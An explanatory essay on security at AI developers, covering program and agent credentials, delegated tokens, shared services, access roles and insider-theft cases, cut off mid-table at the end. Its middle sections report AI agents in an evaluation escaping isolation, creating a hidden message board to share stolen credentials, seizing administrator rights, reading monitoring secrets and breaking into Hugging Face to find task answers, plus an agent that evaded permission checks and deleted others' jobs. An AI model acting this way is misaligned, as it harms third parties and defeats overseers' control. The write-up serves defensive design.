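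Another risk is that companies use the name without isolating the network. A network with "strictly limited" outside connections is more convenient than an air gap, and each exception will have a sensible reason, as did each permission that gave 400 researchers a path to the weights.

These doubts are a weak reason not to build an enclave, though developers shouldn't promise that it will be secure against states. Most attackers are not leading states, and even a leading state has to choose its targets. If an enclave means that a theft takes six months and an insider's help instead of one night, the state's own developers may have matched the model by the time it is stolen.

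## Machine accounts, AI agents and the services they share

Even well-separated zones need some connections, and programs use most of them. A job installs software, reads a dataset and writes results unattended. How far an intruder gets through these connections depends on the programs' credentials and on the services that several zones share.

### How a program proves who it is

A program can't touch a hardware key to log in, so programs have traditionally used a shared secret, such as a password or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends to a service to get access). NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that an API key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. Such a key also tends to give broad access, and people leave copies in configuration files and logs.

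The alternative is for the platform that started the program to vouch for it. SPIFFE, an open standard for program identities, can work like this on a cluster:

1. The scheduler starts a job on one of the machines.
2. A small trusted program on that machine checks facts that the job can't choose for itself, such as which account it runs under and which software it was built from.
3. The cluster's identity service issues a signed credential that names the job and expires within, say, an hour.
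4. The job presents the credential to the dataset store, which checks it much as it would check an employee's token and then looks up what this job may read.
5. The trusted program renews the credential while the job runs and stops when the job ends.

Nobody has to store a password for the job, so there is no password for an intruder to find.

Suppose a cluster runs 1,000 jobs a day with the same key and the company replaces the key every 90 days. If each job has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its credential, perhaps by printing it in a log, the chance of at least one leak before the key is replaced is 1 − 0.99999⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. Whoever finds the key can do anything any of the jobs could do, possibly for weeks. Separate credentials that expire after an hour would leak just as often, but each leak would give access to only one job's data until the credential expired.

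A shared key also slows incident response. People hesitate to revoke it because doing so stops every job that uses it, and the logs show the same name for every job, so it is hard to tell which one caused the problem.

Short-lived credentials don't help much when the program is hostile, since it can use its own valid credential for as long as it runs. The service that issues these credentials is another identity provider, so whoever controls it can impersonate every job on the cluster. It needs the same protection as the provider that handles employees' logins.

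### Whose login an AI agent should use

An AI agent is a program, but its owner can't fully predict what it will do, and text it reads while working may change what it does. A company can let the agent use an employee's login, give it only part of that employee's access, or create an account for it.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name the logs show | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
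| Employee's login | Everything the employee can reach | The employee's | Short trials with nothing valuable nearby |
| Narrowed delegation | The part of the employee's access that the task needs | The agent's and the employee's | Tasks that an employee starts and follows |
| Its own account | Whatever the company grants to the account | The agent's | Permanent jobs that serve a whole team |

Running an agent under the employee's login is popular because it takes no setup. The agent runs on the employee's laptop and has all of the employee's access. If a dataset disappears, the company can't tell from its records whether the employee or the agent deleted it. An agent misled by a planted instruction could also use all ten systems that the hypothetical researcher opens in a day.

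Under narrowed delegation, the employee logs in and the identity provider issues a separate token for the agent. The token names both the employee and the agent, and has its own audience and scope. An action should succeed only if the employee may do it, the company allows agents to do it, and the task requires it. If the employee can open ten systems, agents may use three of those, and the task needs two of the three, the agent gets access to those two.

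Any helper that an agent starts should likewise get no more access than the agent itself has. Otherwise, an agent can gain permissions by delegating. The Anthropic agent that deleted other people's jobs had escaped permission checks in roughly this way.

Giving an agent its own account makes sense for a job like a nightly test run, which shouldn't stop because one employee has left. It is riskier for an assistant that answers questions for many people. If 400 researchers on 20 projects share an assistant, its account has to be able to read all 20 projects, and a researcher on one project could ask it about the other 19. The assistant's tools should therefore check each request against the permissions of the person who made it.

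That check may not be enough, because an agent can combine individually harmless facts into a sensitive answer. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company could decide whether a user may see such an answer, and how to apply least privilege when nobody knows in advance which actions an agent will need.

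One approach is to give an agent very little access at first and let it request more. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" automatically. It mentions a possible remedy called "flight plans", in which a person reviews and approves the planned actions together. That seems better suited to routine work than to research, where the plan often changes after the first result. For research, it is probably better to let agents act freely inside a small zone and require human approval only for the few actions that reach outside it.

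NIST has no finished guidance on any of this. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026). The programme still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but no practice guide yet. The planned work covers agents inside an organisation, including those that write and deploy software, but not agents from untrusted outsiders.

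NIST has also asked for views on agent security more generally. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among respondents that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. A developer can already build the first two columns of the table from existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. But no standard gives the developer a way to tell whether an agent with a valid token is still doing the task it received the token for.

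### When delegated access is too broad

Companies also delegate access to outside tools, often with less thought. Businesses that used Drift, Salesloft's website chatbot, connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records. Drift held a token for each business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens. The intruders used the tokens against more than 700 organisations between 8 and 18 August, according to SC Media.

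One of these was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

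The intruders searched the stolen data for credentials to other systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that this was their main aim. The blast radius of one chatbot's token therefore included any secrets people had typed into a support form.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. This makes old copies useless, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside the supplier, because the supplier receives the new secret too. Cloudflare also recommends restricting the network addresses from which a supplier may connect. The intruder had logged in from rented cloud servers, so this restriction would at least have forced it to work through Drift's own machines.

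In 2026, an intruder reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through Context.ai, a supplier with which Vercel had no contract. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) describes how a Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai consumer product with a company Google account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai stopped an intrusion into its cloud environment in March. According to its *Security Update*, it learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

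Vercel (2026) explains that the intruder used one of these tokens to take over the employee's Google account. That gave access to the employee's Vercel account and, from there, to an internal environment. The intruder could then read settings that Vercel's customers had stored, which can include passwords and keys, unless the customer had marked them as "sensitive". An employee's choice at Vercel therefore exposed customers who had never noticed that option. Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

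SpecterOps argues that narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but Vercel still wouldn't have known the connection existed. The argument is sound, though SpecterOps is a vendor with an interest in making it. The employee created a new attack path into Vercel by clicking a button, and nobody recorded it. An identity provider that blocks unapproved applications by default would have prevented this, but requests from employees who want to try new tools would queue up for approval.

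Broad permissions are risky even when a token is short-lived. Codex used short-lived tokens to fetch users' code from GitHub and kept them in the container where it worked. In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw that could have let an attacker steal one. If a company had given Codex broad permissions, the attacker might have reached many of its repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw and further limited the tokens' scope and lifetime.

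A stronger design would keep the token out of the container. A program outside the container can hold the token and attach it only to permitted requests. An intruder in the container can then misuse the connection but can't steal the token.

| Case | Who held the token | What was too broad | What a narrower grant would have left an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | A supplier, for more than 700 customers | Bulk access to old support cases | New conversations with the chatbot |
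| Vercel, 2026 | A supplier that Vercel had never hired | Full access to an employee's Google account | The few documents the tool needed |
| Codex, 2026 | The container in which the agent worked | Access to many repositories | One repository for the length of one task |

The Drift case also includes a narrower grant. Some customers had connected Drift to their email, and the intruders used those tokens too. But Larsen and colleagues report that the intruders could open only the individually connected mailboxes, not others at the same company.

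### Reading, proposing, merging and deploying

"Access to the repository" is too vague a permission for an agent that works on code. It combines four rights:

- **Read:** see the code.
- **Propose:** submit a change for others to review.
- **Merge:** accept a change into the version that everyone uses.
- **Deploy:** put the merged code to work on the cluster or in a product.

A coding agent usually needs to read code and propose changes, but a person or a separately controlled agent should merge them. Only the build system should hold the deployment credential, and it should accept only merged code. A misled agent can then write a harmful change but can't deploy it alone. This protection weakens if another copy of the same model reviews the change, because a planted instruction that misled the first copy may also mislead the second.

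These limits mainly prevent tampering. They do less to protect algorithmic secrets, which an attacker can steal just by reading the code. When Hacktron hijacked a Codex account, the account's read access was enough to expose OpenAI's monorepo. Code hosts generally grant read access to a whole repository at a time, so a developer that wants an agent to see only part of the code may have to split the monorepo or give the agent a partial copy.

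Permission to propose a code change can also be permission to run code, because many build systems automatically test every proposed change before anyone has reviewed it. During the break-in at Hugging Face on 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents opened a draft proposal in a private repository, and the build system ran their code on a machine inside the company, although nobody ever merged it.

Tests of unreviewed code should therefore run on separate machines with no stored secrets and no network access beyond what the test needs. The test instructions should come from the merged version of the repository, so a proposed change can't loosen the conditions of its own test.

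### Services that join zones

Build systems are one of several services that are useful in every zone. A network diagram may show no connection between two zones, while both connect to the same service.

| Service | Why many zones use it | How it can join them |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, an internal source of public software | Jobs need software but shouldn't contact the internet | It contacts the internet for jobs that may not, and jobs that can write to it can leave files for others |
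| Cache, a store of recently used files | Reusing a copy is faster than fetching a new one | One zone can plant a file that another zone trusts and runs |
| Build system | It turns code into working programs | It runs code from one zone and holds credentials for others |
| Secrets store | Programs need keys to other systems | Whoever can read all of it can enter every zone whose keys it holds |

The earlier plan for an AI developer had six zones and 30 possible one-way connections, most of them closed. If all six zones can write to and read from one shared service, that service provides an indirect route for all 30. The firewall won't show this, because each zone is using an approved connection to the service.

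The safest remedy is to give each strict zone its own copy of the service. For packages, staff can choose which ones are needed, download and check them outside the zone, and copy them in at fixed times. Jobs in the zone may only read the copy and cannot use the service to reach the internet. Each zone also needs its own secrets store, or at least a part of a shared store that no other zone's account can open.

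This is inconvenient because staff have to keep several copies up to date, and researchers have to wait for newly released packages. Ordinary experiments may not justify the delay, but high-risk evaluations do, because they run a fairly predictable set of programs and the model under test may be trying to escape.

### How far OpenAI's agents got

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, including agents under evaluation, escaped their isolated environment through a shared package service. They then misused every kind of service in the table above. OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe the incident and the design choices that let it spread so widely.

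OpenAI ran training and test jobs in containers and had them install software from an internal package service so that they wouldn't contact the internet directly. Many of the jobs used the same credential. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, they needed only the shared credential to do this, not a software flaw. Jobs that were supposed to work alone could pass each other methods and stolen credentials. On 26 June, agents also used the shared credential as the starting point for gaining administrator rights over the service.

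On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through the package service, which had permission to fetch things from outside.

The evaluation encouraged this persistence. Agents had to exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of them had good reason to try every connection it could find.

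OpenAI had warnings in late May, when an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet, and on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a job that was scanning the research network. Responders traced the alert to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

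It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the package service fail late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs and fixed the known weaknesses. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet through the rebuilt service. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or its significance, although two groups of staff had already seen it.

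Removing the shared credential was right, but it addressed only one cause. The service still connected the jobs to each other and to the internet, so the agents could use one more unknown flaw, and they soon built a new message board that needed no credential.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks. They started with login credentials that users had accidentally published, and also exploited flaws in the company's systems. The machines that processed users' datasets held credentials for the wider production environment. From one of these machines, the agents reached a secret belonging to a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool listed about 54 destinations. Another stored key let the agents connect an outside machine to the company's private network and get past the protection around its code.

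The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one such machine to administrator rights in several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, although OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. From 9 July, they replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with one of their own. Any test machine that requested the trusted image could have run the agents' code instead, but OpenAI found none that did.

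On 19 July, agents got from the package service to the machine it ran on and became administrators of the whole cluster. They also obtained tokens for the build system and read 956 secrets. Some of those secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the blast radius of a service for installing software included credentials used for defense.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
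| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of the package service's accounts |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen build-system tokens and read the 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine under the package service |
| 16:35 | Agents start a privileged program of their own on the cluster |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |

The alert came before most of the damage, but the agents had another five and a half hours. Responders may have needed that time to find out what was happening, and a human intruder might have needed it to make any progress.

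Most of the flaws in this incident were unknown when the agents found them, so faster patching would have prevented only part of it. One flaw they used on 19 July was already public. OpenAI had more control over which jobs shared the package service's credential, where the service could connect, and which other credentials could be reached from the machine it ran on.

### The response and the redesign

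Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and realised that OpenAI's own models had probably carried out the break-in. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

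The responders blocked the evaluation completely, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 areas of the package service that agents had used for messages. They cut off outgoing traffic from the environment and later removed the package service from it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity. Four days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which shows how hard it is to list everything that is running, even during a company-wide search.

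OpenAI then changed the design of its research environment:

- Clusters may connect only to approved destinations, and this limit also covers indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links.
- High-risk or untrusted model code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers of network control surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
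- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such code can still reach.
- Additional controls should prevent a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

The second network layer, like a second identity provider, adds much less protection if one administrator account controls both layers. OpenAI calls the layers independent but doesn't say whether different people and accounts manage them.

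The new design also keeps one shared service that connects to the outside, a cached internet service. High-risk jobs may use it for specific tasks, and other jobs may get permission to have it fetch pages live. In May, agents used an earlier service of this kind to send data to Hugging Face. Pages that staff collected in advance would be much safer than live fetching, because a job could read them without sending a new request outside the company.

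OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning to more training and evaluation jobs. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate in hindsight, after studying the case closely.

The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Staff received an accurate alert on 27 June, two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, but the evaluation kept running because nobody had to justify letting it continue.

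## Deciding which researchers may see and change what

People need access limits as much as programs do, but the access a researcher needs changes with every result. Granting access too freely leaves hundreds of people able to read everything, while being too strict makes researchers wait a week to follow up an idea. A company can avoid both problems by making access easy to get and removing it quickly.

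### Roles, reasons and end dates

A job title is a poor guide to what someone needs, so it is better to define roles by task. Fine-tuning a model for mathematics takes one dataset, one checkpoint, a folder for the results and the right to submit jobs to one queue. Together these make a role, and whoever takes on the task gets it. A request could go like this:

1. The researcher chooses the role and the project, and writes a sentence explaining why.
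2. The person responsible for the data approves. For ordinary material, the system can approve automatically if the researcher already belongs to the project.
3. Access begins with an end date, say 14 days later.
4. The system records the reason, the approver and every use.
5. Near the end date, the researcher can renew with one click if the records show recent use. Otherwise the access ends.
6. Every few months, the person responsible for the data reviews everyone who keeps renewing.

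Most of the protection comes from the end date on each permission. Suppose each of 400 researchers needs a certain dataset for four weeks a year. If permissions are permanent, an intruder can read it from any of the 400 accounts, but if they cover only the weeks when each researcher needs the data, about 31 accounts can read it in an average week. An intruder in one of the other accounts can still request access, so somebody has to review requests that don't fit the account holder's work.

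In their RAND report on algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put role-based access at the second of their five levels. The third level adds "just-in-time" privileged access, which gives people powerful rights only while they are using them. It also adds attribute-based rules, which are also based on facts beyond a person's role, such as a file's sensitivity label.

Roles tend to multiply. If twenty projects each have a separate role for each of five tasks, there are 100 roles, and the right one is hard to find. Five role templates with a blank for the project's name are easier to use. Managers also tend to give a newcomer "the same access as" a colleague, which includes every permission the colleague has accumulated over several years.

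Companies often fail to remove access, even when someone asks them to. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Jasmine Wang in September 2026 and told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had then opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Whoever is right about the dismissal, access that expired after two weeks would have ended long before that message arrived.

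Some work can't wait for an approver. If a training run fails at three in the morning, the engineer on call should be able to grant themselves the access they need, which should trigger an immediate alert and a review the next day.

### Two people for weights and production changes

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early policy statement, described a design in which nobody has lasting access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that young AI labs could too.

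Someone requesting access to model weights should name the file, the job that will read it, where the output will go and when the access ends. For a change to production code, a second person should approve one exact version, and any later edit should cancel the approval. Otherwise someone could get a harmless change approved and then replace it with a harmful one.

The rule should also cover changes to network boundaries, sign-in settings and the list of approvers. The list is easy to forget, but if one administrator can add to it alone, that administrator can approve anything.

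Requiring a second person's approval protects much less against an intruder if both people log in through the company's identity provider. The invented figures used earlier were a 0.5% yearly chance that an intruder compromises any one account and a 1% yearly chance for the identity provider. If the two accounts fail independently, the chance that an intruder gets a given pair in the same year is the 1 in 40,000 calculated earlier, or 0.0025%. But if both people approve through the identity provider, whoever controls it can act as both of them. The chance is then 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.000025), or about 1%.

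| Who must approve | Through the company login | With a separate key for each approver |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two named people | 1.0% | 0.0025% |
| Any two of ten people | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Any two of 400 people | 60% | 59% |

Adding a second named approver lowers the risk only from 1.5% to 1.0% with a shared login, but cuts it by a factor of 200 with separate keys. If any colleague can approve, as in the last row, an intruder who can choose among 400 accounts will probably get into two within a year. All the figures are somewhat too high, because an intruder needs both accounts at the same time, not merely in the same year.

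Approvals need a means of proof that doesn't depend on the identity provider. Each approver can have a hardware key that staff register in person, directly with the weight store. The key signs the text of the request and the weight store checks the signature itself, so nobody can reuse the approval for another file. This works only as long as the help desk and the identity provider's administrators can't register a replacement key, because anyone who can do that can approve requests in the approver's name. Approvers also shouldn't share a laptop model, software updates and an administrator if the company can avoid it, since one bad update could compromise both approvers' laptops.

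Software that checks approvals can fail or come under an intruder's control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a stronger method, threshold cryptography, at their third level. A company can split a secret key, such as the one that decrypts the weights, into shares held by different people. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one other point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one person alone knows nothing about the key because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. An administrator who controls the approval software still can't decrypt the weights without enough shares, though this protection ends once the weights are decrypted and in use.

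Requiring a second person's approval doesn't help if that person never refuses. Most requests are honest, so approvers get used to saying yes, and a dishonest researcher can give a plausible reason to a colleague who trusts them. A company can test whether approvers read requests by occasionally sending them a false one.

Anthropic doesn't claim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, and it counts everyone who can request temporary access to weights as one. Making access temporary therefore doesn't shrink this group, which would get smaller only if fewer people could request access.

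### Why methods are harder to confine than weights

RAND's earlier report gave a simple rule that weights at the second level should be kept on servers and never on laptops, which removes a whole group of attacks. No such rule can work for algorithmic secrets, because researchers have to read, discuss and change them all day. Bandwidth limits don't help either, because the secrets are so small.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how hard a method is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memory at the same time, so a thief could copy the repository, steal the document or get a developer to reveal the recipe in conversation. A method's value also has little to do with how easy it is to protect.

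The RAND report lists 44 routes to these secrets, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six include former employees, people who draw information out of researchers in conversation, and people who look over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit a former employee or an exposed password.

A shared AI assistant with broad access is another route to sensitive information. In October 2026, US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If a tool finds itineraries for anyone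 who asks, it may also find training recipes.

The main remedy in the RAND report is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how this changes daily work through an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data. Another team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

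| Level | Measures that limit who sees a method | What Dr. Chen gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company-wide login and monitoring, but no compartments | The full recipe, from a repository open to every employee |
| 2 | Roles; teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
| 3 | Compartments with codewords and lists of authorised people, enforced by the sign-in system; just-in-time privileged access | A summary with the techniques taken out, sent through a monitored channel that raises an alert at the first transfer |
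| 4 | Two-person access; separate encryption keys for each compartment | The same kind of summary, after two approvals, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| 5 | Nobody works in two top compartments; no remote work; separate buildings | The same kind of summary on a physical medium, from people whose names she doesn't know |

From the second level on, Dr. Chen gets much the same information, but the rule becomes harder to get around. At the second level, the barrier is mostly a team leader's judgement. At the fourth, an intruder who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't decrypt the recipe.

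The summary is enough only if she asked the right question. Useful discoveries in research are often things nobody thought to ask about, such as a flaw in the recipe that a data expert would spot immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

A company can choose different levels for different assets, for example the fourth for weights and the second for methods. RAND considers the first two levels a light burden and expects noticeable constraints from the third. At the fourth and fifth, staff may face travel restrictions and have to report personal relationships, and some may have to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security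 was burdensome. Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research, so the report is better evidence about how thieves work than about what researchers would tolerate.

### The monorepo dispute

Compartments are hard to combine with a monorepo. A monorepo lets a researcher search all the code at once, and it lets an engineer who changes a shared component repair everything that depends on it in the same step. Coding agents benefit even more, because they are good at tracing how distant parts of a program affect each other. An agent that sees only part of the code may break other programs while fixing one.

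The case against a monorepo is that read access usually covers the whole repository, and GitHub's approval rules for changes don't limit what people see, as Plumb points out. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, doesn't think monorepos are dangerous in themselves. He worries about one identity having access to so much, and would separate code that belongs to genuinely different security zones.

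Some OpenAI employees complained for years about how widely the company's code exposed its projects. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anybody with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work, according to The Indian Express. The monorepo that holds the code is dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain weights or other critical details of its models.

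People who know OpenAI's systems told the *Wall Street Journal* after the Hacktron break-in that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. Both accounts could be true if the monorepo holds many useful methods but not the most valuable ones. Outsiders can't tell whether that is so, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as critical.

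Splitting the code into 20 repositories doesn't restrict access if all 400 researchers can still read all 20. A more promising compromise is to leave most of the code in the monorepo and move out only the few components that contain valuable methods. Researchers could then use these components in experiments without reading their source. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar at their third level, where the build system brings the sensitive parts together only when a job needs them, then removes them or restricts access afterwards.

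Restricting access to valuable components slows debugging, because a researcher whose experiment fails inside a closed component has to ask someone else to look. Somebody also has to decide which components are valuable, and the answer changes as methods become public or rivals discover them independently.

### Linwei Ding and the case for need-to-know

A need-to-know rule gives people only the information their work requires. Military compartments and information barriers in banks apply the same idea. In AI, the best-documented argument for this rule is the case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019.

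Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while the indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a special network card. Ding didn't tell Google that he was in talks with a Chinese start-up during this period, or that he later founded his own.

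In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him.

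It is unclear how much a need-to-know rule would have helped. Ding worked on the software of Google's AI supercomputers, so he probably needed some of these files for his job. But they covered chips, system software and network cards, which is a lot for one engineer's work, so narrower access would probably have reduced the range of what he could take. End dates on his access might have done little on their own, because he could have copied each file while he was entitled to read it.

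Monitoring seems at least as important here, since the uploads went on for almost a year. They went to Google's own cloud service, which a filter looking for traffic to outside companies might easily let through. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if Ding was in the office when he was in China. Google's door records showed only where the card was, much as a login record shows only where a token was used.

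Some officials would rather decide access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The article argues for vetting people by the risk of their role instead. The Ding case supports this, because Ding had become a permanent resident in 2021, before the first upload, and US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

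### What closed projects cost

OpenAI tightened its rules before most of these events. In July 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing several unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had introduced "tenting", which limits a project's code, data and conversations to named staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) repeats the report that the company had applied this to o1, its first reasoning model. One person said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific projects they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the rules frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

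Under an all-or-nothing rule, people without access can't help, and anyone with access could expose the whole project. If the account is right, the later change reduced both problems.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much such rules slow AI research. The reports on OpenAI contain complaints but no figures, and RAND collected opinions. Anthropic measured the productivity lost on isolated networks but did not publish the results. A developer could measure the slowdown by restricting access to some projects a few months before others and comparing how long researchers wait for an answer from another team and how often two teams run the same experiment.

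Duplicated work is probably the larger of these two drawbacks, because most ideas fail and closed teams are least likely to share their failures. Suppose each of 20 teams has a 20% chance of trying the same bad idea in a year. The company will try it four times on average if the teams can't see one another's results, but usually only once if they can.

Even a rough measurement of the slowdown from closing a project would be useful, because the basic comparison is simple. Suppose closing a project lowers the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 8%, and a theft would shorten the company's lead by half a year. Closing the project then preserves an expected 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 years of lead, or about three weeks, each year. That is worthwhile if it slows the work by less than 6%. Without a measurement of the slowdown, the company can only guess whether to close the project. The comparison leaves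 out the harm a theft does to everyone else, which would justify a larger slowdown.

Competition pushes AI developers towards giving researchers broader access. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders care more about moving fast than about being secure, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and, they hope, leads to breakthroughs. As a result, a stolen login can give an intruder access to a lot of information. In 2023, an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI said the intruder had seen only channels open to the whole company. In late October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic chat channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. In describing the data, Anthropic mentioned only business contacts and basic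 account records.

### Who can still notice a problem

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice that a model is unsafe or that a colleague is behaving badly. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals illustrates the difficulty. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni as well as Wang, and that it suspected all three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three deny sharing any confidential information with outsiders.

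Before this, they had been warning colleagues about possible designs in which a model would do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Staff read the written reasoning to check what a model is doing, and OpenAI used it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had posted a proposal against such designs in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist. If only the people building a design know about it, only they can object, and they are the people most invested in its success.

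A model's design is therefore both one of a developer's most valuable secrets and something safety staff need to know. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes the same overlap in negotiations with outside evaluators. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but strict rules with unclear limits would tend to have that effect, because employees who don't know what counts as a leak will say less to everyone.

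One remedy is to let a few safety reviewers read every project. This adds less security risk than it might seem to. Suppose 400 researchers work on 20 projects, and each account again has a 0.5% yearly chance of compromise.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing a given project's methods | Chance of losing all 20 through one account |
|---|---|---|
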